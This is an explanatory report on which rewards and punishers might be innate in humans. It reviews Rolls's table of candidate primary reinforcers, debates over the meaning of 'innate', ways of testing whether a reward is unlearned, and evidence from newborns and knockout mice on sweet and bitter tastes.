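# Innate primary reinforcers in humans: the candidates and the evidence

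## Primary reinforcers and the list of candidates

A reinforcer is a stimulus or event that changes how often an animal (including a human) performs an action, when it depends on that action. If a rat gets a food pellet each time it presses a lever, and then presses more often, the pellet is a reinforcer. Rewards are the reinforcers an animal works to obtain, and punishers are the ones it works to escape or avoid.

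Psychologists also sort reinforcers by where their value comes from. A primary reinforcer rewards or punishes without the animal having learned to associate it with another reinforcer. A secondary reinforcer, such as money, gets its value from such an association. Suppose a hungry person finds an unfamiliar fruit, whose sight has no particular value for them. They bite into it and it tastes sweet. On the standard account, the sweetness is rewarding the first time they taste it. Afterwards the sight of the fruit has value too, and the person will climb a tree or pay a shopkeeper to get one. The taste is the primary reinforcer and the sight is a secondary one. One bite can be enough for this learning, and it can reverse just as fast. Rolls (2016) points out in *Motivation Explained* that if the same object later tastes of salt, the animal stops reaching for it and may push it away.

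### Rolls's theory and his table

Edmund Rolls, a neuroscientist in Oxford, has built a general theory of emotion on this distinction. In *A Theory of Emotion, and its Application to Understanding the Neural Basis*, Rolls (1990) defined emotions as states produced by instrumental reinforcers, which an animal can obtain or avoid by acting. He credited Millenson, Weiskrantz and Gray with earlier versions of the idea. For example, a tone that has regularly come before pain produces fear. Relief follows when a punisher stops or doesn't come, and a missing reward produces anger if the animal can do something about it and sadness if it can't. In later versions of the theory, motivation is the state an animal is in while it works for a reinforcer, before the outcome is known. Genes specify the primary reinforcers, perhaps 100 of them in Rolls's estimate, as goals, and the animal learns which actions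 reach them.

The fullest recent list of these goals is in Rolls's *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* (2023). It has just under fifty entries, which Rolls presents as examples.

| Group | Rewards | Punishers |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | Salt (when the body lacks salt), sweet (when it lacks energy), umami (the savoury taste of glutamate) | Bitter, sour, tannic acid |
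| Odour | Pheromones, depending on hormonal state | Putrefying odour |
| Body senses | Touch, grooming, washing, temperatures that help keep the body at its normal warmth | Pain, other temperatures |
| Sight | Youthfulness, beauty (such as symmetry), secondary sexual characteristics, smiles, blue sky, cover and open space, flowers | Snakes, threatening faces |
| Hearing | Soothing vocalisations | Warning calls, aggressive vocalisations |
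| Reproduction | Courtship, sexual behaviour, mate guarding, nest building, attachment of parents and of infants, a mate's status, wealth and body size | An infant's crying |
| Other | Novelty, sleep, altruism to kin, altruism that others return, group acceptance and reputation, control over actions, play, moderate danger and excitement, exercise, mindreading, solving an intellectual problem, storing and collecting, home and territory, some responses such as pecking in chickens, breathing | Altruism that others do not return |

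Sweetness and reputation are very different sorts of candidate. The tongue has receptors for sweetness, and an experimenter can give or withhold a drop of sugar solution and count lever presses. Reputation has no receptor because it consists of what other people think, which a person must infer from greetings and much other evidence before responding to it. Rolls notes that a social greeting might indicate acceptance, which leaves open whether the goal is the greeting itself or the social standing it indicates.

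Flowers are at least visible, but Rolls lists them because they may indicate fruit later in the season, and he puts a question mark after that reason. A sight that predicts fruit is much like the sight of the fruit itself in the example above, so flowers look like a candidate for a secondary reinforcer. One could argue that an inherited preference would be especially useful here, because the weeks between blossom and fruit would make the association hard to learn, but Rolls does not discuss this in the table. Mindreading, which means working out what others think or intend, is something a person does. If it is a primary reward, the value has to attach to doing it, or perhaps to getting the answer right, and an experimenter would first have to decide which.

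The table contains very little evidence for its entries. Most come with a reason why the reward or punisher would have been useful. For example, bitterness indicates possible poison, and sleep saves food and keeps an animal out of danger. Others, including touch, washing, play and control over actions, are labelled only "reward". Only the entry on tannic acid cites a study, alongside a remark that animals probably feel this substance in the mouth rather than taste it. Rolls refers to his own earlier work for the table as a whole.

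A reinforcer's usefulness is weak evidence that it is innate, because animals also learn to value what is good for them. In an example from Rolls, an animal that lacks a particular vitamin comes to prefer the flavour of a food containing it only after eating the food and feeling better some time later. Rolls does not claim that the list is certain. When he introduced an almost identical table in 2016, he described its contents as possible primary reinforcers "in at least some species" and allowed that some might turn out to be secondary. The table is best read as a set of hypotheses, some much better supported than others.

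### Reinforcers, reflexes and Pavlovian responses

An animal can respond to a stimulus in a way that benefits it without the stimulus being a reward or a punisher. A circuit in the spinal cord pulls a hand back from a hot plate. Simple organisms move up a chemical gradient towards food, a fixed approach response called a taxis. In both cases natural selection has linked one stimulus to one response, and the organism does not need to represent a goal to respond.

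Pavlovian conditioning adds learning but still requires no goal. A dog that regularly hears a bell before being fed learns to salivate at the bell. The food arrives whatever the dog does, and the bell may simply have become linked to salivation. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, makes the same argument about freezing and changes in heart rate, which many laboratories have used as measures of fear. But the same kind of pairing also gives secondary reinforcers their value. The dog may have become willing to work to hear the bell, and salivation alone cannot show whether it has.

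Rolls therefore counts a stimulus as a reward only if an animal will learn an arbitrary action to obtain it. Suppose a rat will learn either to raise its tail or to lower it for a piece of food. No inherited connection between food and tail movement could produce both results, so the food must be acting as a goal, for which the animal learns whatever movement works. By the same standard, the faces that animals make at sweet and bitter liquids are poor evidence of reward, because Rolls notes that they persist when only the brainstem remains to control behaviour.

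The demand also fits Rolls's view that rewards and punishers let genes specify goals rather than movements, which makes behavior more flexible. If an animal has learned only to jump left at a tone to avoid a shock, and a barrier then goes up on the left, it has to suffer more shocks while it finds another response by trial and error. An animal that has learned to fear the tone can try something else at once.

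Even an arbitrary action does not quite prove that the animal wants the outcome, because after long practice the action can become a habit, which the stimulus triggers whether or not the animal still wants the outcome. The usual check is to devalue the reward, for instance by letting the animal eat its fill of the food beforehand. If it still performs the action when next given the chance, the action is no longer goal-directed.

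### Is the definition circular?

If a reinforcer is whatever strengthens an action, it seems empty to explain the strengthening by the reinforcer. Postman (1947) raised this objection in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*. Edward Thorndike's law of effect held that satisfying consequences strengthen the responses that lead to them, and Postman wrote that a critic might reduce it to "The animal does what it does because it does it". His concern was that experimenters could usually find out what was satisfying only by watching what the animal learned.

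The best-known reply is by the psychologist Paul Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*. Meehl imagines a Martian with no notion of pleasure or need watching a rat in a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but eventually it nearly always turns right. The Martian lists the effects of a right turn. The rat twists its body to the right, gets closer to a green wall, the North Pole and a dynamo across the campus, enters a wooden box with knots in the wood, and finds a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these one at a time and finds that only the seeds affect which way the rat learns to turn.

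So far this is a fact about one response in one maze. Next the Martian tries the seeds with lever pressing, chain pulling and marble rolling, and they strengthen those too. Meehl calls such a reinforcer trans-situational, and he calls the claim that all reinforcers are trans-situational the Weak Law of Effect. The law would be false if some event strengthened one response but could not strengthen another that the animal was known to be able to learn. Meehl makes an exception for cases where a stronger response gets in the way. For example, a very hungry cat will probably never learn to carry fresh liver across a room and leave it in a box. Outside such cases, we can predict from the maze experiment that the seeds will also strengthen lever pressing, and that prediction can turn out wrong. Once the seeds are known to be trans-situational, using them to explain new learning is no more circular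 than saying that a door keeps closing because it has a spring attached.

Meehl's argument seems right, and it justifies calling something a reinforcer, but not calling it primary. He sets aside the individual histories that create secondary reinforcers, and money would pass his test because people will do many different things to get it.

David Premack raised a harder difficulty in *Toward Empirical Behavior Laws* (1959), where he proposed that any response will reinforce any other that the animal performs at a lower rate when both are freely available. He gave a Cebus monkey a lever and a hinged door, separately at first, and it worked the lever about 50 times a session and the door about 100 times. When the monkey had to press the lever to unlock the door, lever presses rose to about 120. When it had to work the door to unlock the lever, door openings did not rise. This was only one monkey,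 but Premack also tested a first-grade class of 33 children with a pinball machine and a chocolate dispenser. Most of them played more than they ate. When these children had to eat a chocolate before each turn at pinball, the median child ate 19 more pieces than before, compared with 4 more among those who could play pinball without eating first. For the children who preferred chocolate, the chocolate reinforced playing. The experimenter had to prompt some of the children to start, and Premack wanted cleaner demonstrations in animals that cannot talk.

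In 1962 experiments described by Eisenberger and colleagues (1967), Premack arranged conditions so that the same rats were more inclined to run in a wheel at one time and to drink at another. Whichever activity was more probable reinforced the other. *The economics of reinforcement*, a Tufts University teaching handout based on Premack's work, explains that rats with plenty of water drink more in order to run, and thirsty rats run more in order to drink. The effect could be large. An abstract reproduced by the Behaviorist Book Club describes rats that had to make between 10 and 300 licks to free the wheel for 2 to 20 seconds, and their licking increased.

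Premack concluded that no species has a fixed set of reinforcing stimuli, which would make a list like Rolls's a mistake in principle. The reversals between running and drinking do not quite show this, because a fixed list of goals would also produce them if the goals' values rose and fell with the state of the body. Thirst raises the value of water, and Rolls's own table lists salt as rewarding only to an animal short of salt. Meehl has a similar defence, because he counts the deprivation schedule as part of the reinforcer.

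Neither defence covers the other half of Premack's claim, that an event can reinforce a less probable response and, with the animal in the same state, fail to reinforce a more probable one. Meehl said this kind of case would break the Weak Law, though he also thought the law could survive exceptions if someone could specify where they occur, which Premack's rule does. (Simply Psychology's *Premack Principle* explains a successor theory by Timberlake and Allison, in which an activity becomes reinforcing when something holds it below its usual level.) A failure to reinforce one particular action is therefore weak evidence against including that event on the list of candidates, unless the experimenter knows how much the animal does of each activity when left alone. The monkey's door seems to have had value without any pairing with food, but nobody supposes that a liking for hinged doors is itself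 innate, so the entry on the list would have to be something broader, such as novelty or control.

### Rewards without receptors

Wolfram Schultz, a Cambridge neurophysiologist known for recordings from dopamine neurons, argues in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (2015) that rewards can be identified only through behaviour. He defines a reward as anything that makes an individual come back for more. Eyes have receptors for light, and physics and chemistry can describe what those receptors detect. Rewards, however, reach the brain through all the senses, and no receptor responds to their being rewarding. *What Can Different Brains Do with Reward?* (2011), a textbook chapter, makes the same point about receptors and infers that animals must learn the sensory properties of rewards.

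Schultz and Rolls disagree less than they seem to. Rolls also defines a reward by what an animal will work for, and he agrees that detecting a taste and valuing it are separate steps. He reports that neurons in the primary taste cortex of monkeys respond to a sweet taste whether or not the monkey is hungry, while neurons one stage further on, in the orbitofrontal cortex, respond only when it is hungry. Some of the remaining disagreement is over the word "primary". Schultz uses it for rewards that serve survival and reproduction directly, chiefly food, drink and sex. He says that most primary rewards in this sense are learned, which would be a contradiction under Rolls's definition.

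The dispute is over how much unlearned value attaches to things an animal can sense. Schultz accepts that some does, and gives parental affection and babies' attention to faces as likely examples of innate attraction. But he thinks innate recognition of every useful object would require a great many neurons, and that learning does this more efficiently. He applies this even to taste. The innate reward of an apple may be the rise in blood sugar after someone eats it, which is too slow and faint to notice, and the sweetness may serve at least partly as a learned signal that the sugar is coming. In that case, the taste of the fruit, the textbook example of a primary reinforcer, would owe some of its value to learning, just as the sight of the fruit does.

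## What "innate" means and what counts as evidence

If sweetness owes part of its value to the sugar that follows, as Schultz suggests, it isn't clear whether to call sweetness an innate reward. Psychologists have listed innate human tendencies for over a century without settling what "innate" means. William James listed about forty human instincts in 1890, including an impulse to conceal love affairs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009), more than 600 books and articles on instinct appeared in the United States and England between 1900 and 1920, and lists of human instincts ranged from two entries to 110. Few people cite this work now. Rolls's figure of about 100 goals would be near the top of that range, which doesn't count against it but is a reason to set strict criteria for including a candidate.

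### Six senses of the word

When scientists call a trait innate, they usually mean at least one of these things:

- The animal has it at birth.
- Nearly all normal members of the species have it.
- The animal did not learn it.
- It develops in much the same way in many different environments. The philosopher André Ariew (1996), in *Innateness and Canalization*, makes this a matter of degree. A trait is more innate the more firmly its development is "canalized", or bound to reach the same end state whatever conditions the animal starts in or meets along the way.
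- No psychological process, such as conditioning or inference, explains how the animal acquired it, although biology might. This is the philosopher Richard Samuels's proposal, and he adds that the trait must develop under normal conditions.
- It is an adaptation, which means that it spread because natural selection favoured it.

A trait can be an adaptation and still have to be learned. All normal ospreys catch live fish from the surface of the water with their talons, and Mameli and Bateson (2006), in *Innateness and the sciences*, explain how this could be an adaptation. Suppose a mutation once made some ospreys inclined to learn to fish, these birds left more young, and the mutation spread. Fishing would then be an adaptation in the ordinary Darwinian sense, because selection favours birds that end up able to fish, whether or not they had to learn how. Yet each osprey still has to learn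 to fish, through a long and complicated process.

The usefulness of the entries in Rolls's table therefore does not prove that their value is unlearned. Shea (2012), in *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation*, calls the inference from "adaptation" to "innate" to "unlearned" highly unreliable for humans in particular, because our long childhoods let many useful traits develop through learning and culture.

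A different problem with canalization is that a trait can be sensitive to one part of the environment and insensitive to another. Male brown-headed cowbirds develop their species' song with little influence from other males, but females' reactions during courtship shape it. Song sparrows depend heavily on hearing other males. The cowbird's song is more innate than the song sparrow's if we look only at exposure to males, but less innate than most sparrows' songs if we look at courtship. The philosophers Paul Griffiths and Edouard Machery conclude that traits do not lie on a single scale from innate to acquired.

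### Lehrman's criticism and Lorenz's reply

Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen founded ethology, which studies behaviour as a product of evolution. In their early work they counted a behaviour as innate if it was constant in form and typical of the species, and if it appeared complete in animals reared alone or without practice. Their main tool was the deprivation experiment, in which an animal grows up without a particular experience and the experimenter then checks whether the behaviour appears anyway. For example, Lorenz observed female mallards that had grown up only among pintails. They showed no sexual interest in pintail drakes, but began the courtship behaviour of their own species as soon as they first saw a mallard drake.

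In 1953 the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman published a critique of this approach. He collected studies showing that some supposedly fixed behaviours depend on feedback from the environment as they develop, even in animals reared in isolation. He also objected to the logic of the experiment, because an isolated animal still grows up in an environment, with a temperature, a body of its own and objects to bump into. If a behaviour appears in such an animal, the experiment shows that the behaviour does not require whatever was missing, but not that it is innate.

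The paper revealed a deep disagreement between European ethologists and American comparative psychologists. *A Discussion on Instinct, Paris, 1954* (Kohn, 2024) describes how leading figures from both fields met the following year to argue about it. Tinbergen largely came to agree with Lehrman. By 1963 he thought that calling behaviour innate was "heuristically harmful" and that a deprivation experiment can show only which parts of the environment had no influence on the behaviour.

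Lorenz gave some ground too. In a book of 1965 he accepted that no behaviour develops without an environment, and he moved the distinction to the information that makes a behaviour fit its surroundings. Calluses are his kind of example. If a woman has calluses on her palms, they match the places where her skin gets rubbed, and the rubbing itself explains the match. Ostriches are born with calluses where their legs will later press on the ground. Nothing has pressed on them yet, so the match must come from the genome, where natural selection put it. Lorenz said the same of male stickleback fish, which attack objects that are red underneath, as rival males are. A male that has never met another male does this too, and he could hardly have found out the colour of his rivals from water, oxygen and food. (Mameli and Bateson note that Tinbergen's original stickleback experiment had not been successfully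 replicated.)

Lehrman answered in 1970 that there is no sharp distinction between experience that supplies information and experience that merely keeps development going. Gilbert Gottlieb's work on mallard ducklings illustrates this. Ducklings call from inside the egg, and hearing these calls makes them better at recognising the adult mallard's call after they hatch. But the two calls are quite different, so the ducklings have not heard the call they come to recognise.

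Lehrman seems right about what isolation can show, but Lorenz's question about where the match comes from is still worth asking about rewards. If an animal works for something that is good for it, either its own experience taught it to do so or something else explains the match.

### Why "unlearned" is the useful sense here

Some critics would rather drop the word "innate". In *What is Innateness?*, Griffiths (2001) argues that it is "irretrievably confused" because it rests on a folk belief that each species has an inner nature which its members express. Griffiths and colleagues later gave people descriptions of birdsong and found that they would call a song innate given evidence either that the environment didn't affect it or that all birds of that species sang it. Joshua Knobe and Richard Samuels gave similar descriptions to scientists, expecting them to do better, but the scientists answered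 much as other people did.

Mameli and Bateson examined 26 definitions of "innate" and found a fault in each. For example, no trait is "genetically determined", since genes do nothing by themselves, and every trait is "genetically influenced". They judged eight of the definitions reasonably clear and useful, but these pick out different properties, and nobody has properly investigated whether those properties tend to occur together. A researcher might show that a trait is present at birth, call it innate, and then conclude without further evidence that experience cannot change it. In an earlier paper, Bateson advised researchers to say what they mean.

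One reason to keep the word "innate" is that the confusion comes from switching between its senses, so writers should be able to avoid it by picking one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* treats the concept as sound because cognitive scientists go on using it. That is a weaker defence, since psychologists also used "instinct" a great deal in 1910.

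Choosing a definition of "innate" is fairly easy for reinforcers, because primary and secondary reinforcers are already distinguished by whether their value is learned. In this report, a reinforcer is innate if its value does not come from the animal learning, before or after birth, what the stimulus leads to.

Ritchie defends a similar definition in *What's wrong with the minimal conception of innateness in cognitive science?*. On this definition, a process can be learning only if it takes input from the environment and generalises from it by some rule, such as conditioning. For instance, spontaneous bursts of activity in the retina help to wire up the visual system early in mammalian development. The wiring follows the sort of rule that learning often follows, but it is not learning because the input comes from inside the animal. Ritchie explicitly counts it as learning when someone comes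 to like a thing because it has occurred together with something pleasant, and this is the process that matters most here.

This definition counts some odd cases as innate. Philosophers imagine a pill that gives you fluent Latin without your having learned it. More realistically, a brain injury can change someone's personality, and it could presumably change what they find rewarding. Ritchie replies that such cases are outside the debate, because neither side offers them as an alternative to learning. That is reasonable, but it leaves "unlearned" a weaker claim than Rolls's "gene-specified". Ruling out learning does not show that genes specify the goal, that natural selection favoured it, that everyone shares it, or that experience cannot later reverse it.

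Whether a trait counts as innate also depends on what counts as learning. Shea argues that a narrow definition of learning makes many flexible traits count as unlearned, while a wide one makes many universal, stable traits count as learned. The definition above takes the narrow view. If a baby comes to prefer a sound merely because it has heard it often, without anything good following, the definition does not exclude the preference, because the baby has not learned what the sound leads to. But experience still produced the preference, so listing that sound as an innate reward without mentioning the exposure would be misleading.

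### Four questions to ask of each candidate

It helps to split the claim that something is an innate reinforcer into four questions:

1. Does the animal detect the stimulus?
2. Does the stimulus draw a response?
3. Does it reinforce an arbitrary action?
4. Does it do so without prior learning?

Lorenz's female mallard can tell a mallard drake from a pintail, so she detects something about him, and she responds by courting. But courtship alone doesn't show whether the sight of a drake is a reward. To find out, an experimenter would have to show her a drake only after she does something unrelated, such as pecking a key, and see whether she pecks more.

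For a reinforcer to be innate, its reinforcing value must not be learned. A baby could be born able to taste a substance and grimace at it, but learn to avoid it only after it had made the baby ill. The tasting and the grimace would be innate, but the substance would be a secondary punisher. Studies that record only a facial expression therefore can't answer the last two questions, even if the expression appears minutes after birth.

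Testing for reinforcement makes it harder to rule out learning. A rat learning to press a lever for sugar solution drinks the solution many times, so by the time it presses reliably, the taste may have gained some value in the way Schultz describes. The experimenter therefore has to look at the earliest trials or deliver the taste without the sugar. Even a good answer to the third question can leave the fourth unanswered.

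### Newborns

Suppose newborns suck faster on a dummy when this produces a certain stimulus. Sucking is hardly an arbitrary action for a newborn, but the experimenter can also make the stimulus depend on slower sucking. If babies learn whichever rate works, as Rolls's rat learns to raise or lower its tail, the stimulus is acting as a reward. The argument then goes:

- **Premise:** The stimulus reinforces an action in newborns.
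- **Premise:** Newborns have had no opportunity to learn what it leads to.
- **Conclusion:** Its value is unlearned.

In the argument from newborns, the premise most likely to fail is that they have had no opportunity to learn. Babies can learn in the womb, where they are exposed to some flavours and sounds, and a baby tested on its second day has fed and been held many times. The argument is therefore much stronger for a stimulus that cannot reach a foetus, and for babies tested before their first feed.

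The reverse argument, that a value absent at birth must be learned, is worse. Human smiles reliably appear in the fifth or sixth week, and much sexual and parental behaviour doesn't appear until adulthood. Studies of newborns therefore provide almost no evidence about the entries in Rolls's table on courtship, mate guarding or caring for infants.

### Agreement across cultures

People find it natural to treat universality as a sign of innateness. For *Essentialist Biases in Reasoning About Emotions*, psychologists wanted to know which emotions people think are innate. They asked participants whether a hunter-gatherer who had never dealt with Westerners would recognise each one. Applied to reinforcers, the reasoning is:

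- **Premise:** People in very different societies, with little contact between them, find the stimulus rewarding.
- **Premise:** If they had learned its value, people in different societies would have learned different values.
- **Conclusion:** Its value is unlearned.

The weak premise here is that different societies would have taught different values. The philosopher Stephen Stich pointed out that people everywhere believe that water quenches thirst, because it does so everywhere. For the same reason, the sight of water could be rewarding in every society and still be a secondary reinforcer. A mother's face could also become rewarding in every culture, because mothers everywhere feed and comfort their babies.

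Evidence from newborns does not necessarily solve this problem. Every hearing foetus is exposed to its mother's voice, so a preference learned in the womb could also appear at birth and in every culture. Agreement across cultures is more persuasive when the stimulus has different consequences in different places, or when some of the people have never encountered it. The task also matters, because naming or rating a photograph shows that people can recognise or judge it, but not whether they would work to see it again.

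Disagreement is not conclusive either. Two societies might start with the same unlearned value and teach their children to override it in different ways.

### Deprivation experiments

A deprivation experiment goes at the opportunity to learn directly:

- **Premise:** The stimulus reinforces an action when the animal first encounters it.
- **Premise:** The experimenter withheld every experience from which the animal could have learned its value.
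- **Conclusion:** Its value is unlearned.

Lehrman's criticism applies to the claim that the experimenter withheld everything relevant. But it has less force against "unlearned" than against Lorenz's original sense of "innate", because to show that something is unlearned, the experimenter needs to exclude only experiences that could teach the animal what the stimulus leads to. For example, being licked by their mother is an important environmental influence on male rat pups' sexual performance as adults, but it need not involve the pups learning that one event predicts another.

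Even so, researchers can easily miss a relevant experience. Few people would have guessed that hearing its own calls in the egg helps a duckling recognise an adult's. An animal can also generalise from a similar experience. A rat that has never tasted an artificial sweetener has still tasted the sugar in its mother's milk, so the sweetener is not its first experience of sweetness.

If the deprived animal shows no interest in the stimulus, this does not prove that normal animals learn its value. Isolation may have harmed the animal more generally. Or the animal may have inherited a readiness to learn the value very quickly (prepared learning) rather than the value itself.

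Nobody can ethically rear a child in isolation to test which rewards are innate. The closest substitute is to argue that ordinary childhood doesn't provide the experience needed to learn a particular reward. Noam Chomsky made this kind of argument about language, claiming that children master rules of grammar that they hear too little evidence to learn. A similar argument about a reward would need a good record of what children have experienced, because a single bite of an unfamiliar fruit can make its appearance rewarding.

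### Knockouts

Geneticists can disable a chosen gene, usually in mice, and see what changes. The tempting inference is:

- **Premise:** Normal mice work for the stimulus, and mice without the gene do not.
- **Premise:** If the value of a stimulus depends on a gene, the animal did not learn that value.
- **Conclusion:** The value of the stimulus is unlearned.

The flaw is in the second premise. Suppose the gene makes a receptor that mice need to detect the stimulus. A mouse without the gene will not work for the stimulus, whether normal mice are born valuing it or learn to. Similarly, a person blind from birth because of a faulty gene will not work for the sight of a banknote, but that does not make banknotes a primary reward. A receptor knockout therefore shows that detecting the stimulus requires the gene, which is relevant to the first of the four questions.

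Removing a gene that acts further into the brain leaves the mouse able to detect the stimulus, but this does not settle whether the stimulus's value is innate, because animals also need genes in order to learn. If the mouse tastes something normally and does not care about it, it may be unable to form the association through which other mice come to value it. The osprey's imagined mutation would have the same effect, because ospreys without it would not fish and ospreys with it would still have to learn.

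Studies of inherited differences between people have a related limitation, because heritability is a poor guide to innateness, as Ariew shows. Heritability is the share of the variation in a population that is associated with genetic variation. Almost everyone has opposable thumbs, but if the few people without them lack them because of a drug their mothers took in pregnancy, the heritability of having opposable thumbs is close to zero. Likewise, sweetness could be an unlearned reward for everyone even if all the differences in how much people like it came from their diets.

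Knockouts are much more useful when they also serve as deprivation experiments, as in the studies of mice that had never tasted sweet or bitter. A mouse that lacks a taste receptor from conception has never had the taste, even in the womb or in its mother's milk, so it can't have learned what the taste leads to. If an experimenter then activates the pathway beyond the missing receptor and the mouse will work to switch that activity on or off, learning is a poor explanation.

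## Sweet and bitter tastes

Sweet and bitter tastes have more evidence than most of the candidates in Rolls's table. An experimenter can put a drop on a newborn's tongue before the baby's first feed, and geneticists have bred mice that can taste neither. Rolls (2011), in *Chemosensory Learning in the Cortex*, calls taste a primary reinforcer because an animal accepts a sweet taste and rejects a bitter one the first time it tastes them. He thinks genes specify the receptors on the tongue, and dedicated nerve pathways connect each kind of receptor to the parts of the brain that represent value. This evidence falls short of the standard he sets elsewhere, though, because accepting and rejecting a taste are not arbitrary actions.

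### Newborns' faces

Jacob Steiner first noticed in adults that a given taste produced much the same facial expression whatever the person's age or background, and that the strength of the solution made little difference. To find out whether these expressions were innate, he tested babies between about 3 and 10 hours old who had not yet had any milk. Steiner (1997) reports in *Taste-acceptance and taste-aversion reflected by behavioral manifestations in man and animals* that they made the same faces as the adults. Sugar produced lip-licking, a relaxed expression and sometimes a brief smile. Quinine, a very bitter plant compound, made them shut their eyes, turn down the corners of their mouths and gape. Plain water just made them swallow.

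*The Relationship Between Infant Facial Expressions and Food Acceptance* (Forestell and Mennella, 2017) reports that each drop was half a millilitre and that the sweet one contained about 250 grams of sugar per litre, more than twice as much as cola.

Because descriptions like "smiling" depend on the observer's judgment, Ganchrow and colleagues used a stricter method in *Neonatal facial expressions in response to different qualities and intensities* (1983). They filmed 23 newborns tasting water, two strengths of sugar solution, two strengths of urea (which is bitter) and one of quinine, then scored the tapes double-blind. Some movements appeared with every liquid, including water. Others consistently accompanied one taste, and a stronger solution produced more of them, which it had not done in Steiner's adults.

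Later, Diana Rosenstein and Harriet Oster coded individual facial muscle movements in 12 babies about two hours old. At the first taste of sugar, the babies briefly wrinkled their noses or raised their cheeks, as if they disliked it. Then their faces relaxed and they sucked. They gaped at quinine and pursed their lips at citric acid, as Steiner had found, but none of them smiled at sugar. Steiner's babies had seemed to enjoy sugar largely because they smiled. Without the smile, the reaction looks like the start of a feed. *The Regulation of Energy Intake in Infancy* (Crandall, Loch and colleagues, 2025) reports that infants up to six months old make only 3 to 5% more of the expressions associated with liking when they taste sugar than when they taste water.

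### Is the face a reflex?

Steiner also tested newborns with anencephaly or hydranencephaly, malformations in which most or all of the forebrain is missing. They had not fed yet either, and they made the same faces. The forebrain includes the orbitofrontal cortex, where Rolls thinks the primate brain first represents a taste as a reward. If a baby can gape at quinine without it, the brainstem must be able to turn the taste into the movement by itself. Steiner called this the gustofacial reflex, and like other reflexes it requires no goal.

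In a baby with an intact brain, the facial reaction to a taste may still be more than a reflex. Castro, Cole and Berridge (2015), in *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, argue that in rats the reaction tracks how much the animal likes the taste. Hungry rats make more positive movements in response to sugar than full rats do, and rats gape at a sweet taste that was previously followed by nausea. After a cut through the brain at the level of the midbrain, a rat still makes the basic faces, but hunger no longer changes them and the rat can no longer learn the aversion. So the brainstem seems to produce the movements and the forebrain to adjust them.

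This makes the face better evidence of liking, but liking a taste and working for it do not always occur together. Castro and colleagues describe rats that stop eating after a toxin destroys their dopamine neurons, yet still make normal "liking" faces when an experimenter puts sugar in their mouths. Steiner found that patients with depression made much weaker faces of acceptance at sweet tastes, although they could still rate the tastes adequately.

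### Drinking, sucking and turning the head

Newborns also drink more of a sugar solution than of water, whether the sugar is sucrose, glucose, fructose or lactose. For sweetness, then, the evidence from how much babies drink is consistent with the evidence from their facial expressions.

Newborns' facial reactions to bitter tastes don't match how much they drink. In Ganchrow's study, newborns gaped at urea at 0.15 and 0.25 moles per litre, and gaped more at the stronger concentration. But in feeding studies that Forestell and Mennella review, newborns drank as much of a weak sugar solution containing 0.18 to 0.48 moles of urea per litre as of the sugar solution alone. Babies only began to reject the mixture at about two weeks old.

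One explanation is that the sugar partly masked the urea. Forestell and Mennella suggest instead that babies only later become able to regulate how much of a bitter liquid they drink. A third possibility is that bitterness has no negative value at birth and acquires it during the first two weeks. Babies seem unlikely to learn this, because a two-week-old who has had only milk has tasted few bitter things, and even fewer that did any harm. Maturation seems more likely, but the drinking studies can't separate it from masking. They do show that a gape at birth does not guarantee that the baby will avoid the liquid.

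Sucking harder for a sweeter liquid probably doesn't count as working for a reward, because newborns suck in response to anything sweet. Natural selection could have linked sweetness directly to sucking, so that sweet liquid makes a baby suck, which brings more sweet liquid, without the baby having any goal. Sucking can be a good test with other rewards. In *High amplitude sucking and newborns* (1997), changes in speech sounds reinforced newborns' sucking, and we are unlikely to inherit a link between syllables and sucking. Testing sweetness would require the version in which newborns must suck more slowly to get the sweet liquid.

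Siqueland and Lipsitt (1966) studied a more arbitrary action, the head turn that newborns sometimes make towards a touch on the cheek. When some babies were given a little sugar solution each time they turned, they went from turning on roughly 30% of trials to roughly 80%. In another experiment, a sound accompanied each touch, and turning brought sugar with one sound but not with a second. The babies learned to turn more for the first sound, and when the experimenters swapped the sounds, the babies came to turn more for the second. Tarullo et al. (2016) cite this work as evidence that babies can learn from the consequences of their actions in the first few days of life.

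Pavlovian conditioning could also explain why Siqueland and Lipsitt's babies turned their heads. They might have turned because the sound had come to predict sugar, rather than because turning brought them sugar. In *Classical conditioning in newborn humans 2-48 hours of age*, Blass and colleagues stroked newborns' foreheads just before giving them sugar solution. After 18 sugar trials, they kept stroking but stopped giving sugar. The babies for whom stroking had signalled sugar turned their heads and sucked more when stroked, although they had never needed to turn their heads to get sugar. Giving babies sugar for turning *away* from the touch could help distinguish the two explanations.

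Blass's result is still some of the best evidence that sugar matters to newborns. When the sugar stopped, 7 of the 8 babies in the experimental group cried, compared with 1 of the 16 controls. It isn't obvious why a reflex would produce crying when an expected drop doesn't arrive, whereas Rolls's theory predicts distress at a missing reward. Sugar also affects more than facial expressions. *A new look at some old mechanisms in human newborns* reports that it changed newborns' crying, heart rate and hand-to-mouth movements.

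Older animals give clearer evidence of working for a taste. Crandall and colleagues describe a task in which infants from nine months old press a button to earn a favourite food, but food has many properties besides sweetness. Sheffield and Roby (1950) isolated the taste by using saccharin, which is sweet but provides no energy. Hungry rats learned to choose the correct arm of a maze to get it. This action is arbitrary, so the sweet taste was acting as a reward. However, these rats had already tasted sweetness in their mothers' milk.

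### From the tongue to the brain

In mice, researchers can trace a taste signal from the receptor into the brain. A taste bud contains 50 to 150 cells. Some of them carry the sweet receptor, which is made of two proteins, T1R2 and T1R3. Others carry T2R receptors, which detect bitter compounds. Humans have 25 working T2R receptors and mice have 35, so each species can detect many different poisons.

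Disabling a few of these receptors removes only some bitter tastes. In *Genetic mutation of Tas2r104/Tas2r105/Tas2r114 cluster leads to a loss of taste perception*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave mice a choice between water and a bitter solution for 48 hours, with 12 or 13 mice per group. Mice with mutations in two or three neighbouring T2R genes stopped responding to cycloheximide, an antibiotic that normal mice strongly avoid, and lost sensitivity to some other bitter compounds, including quinine.

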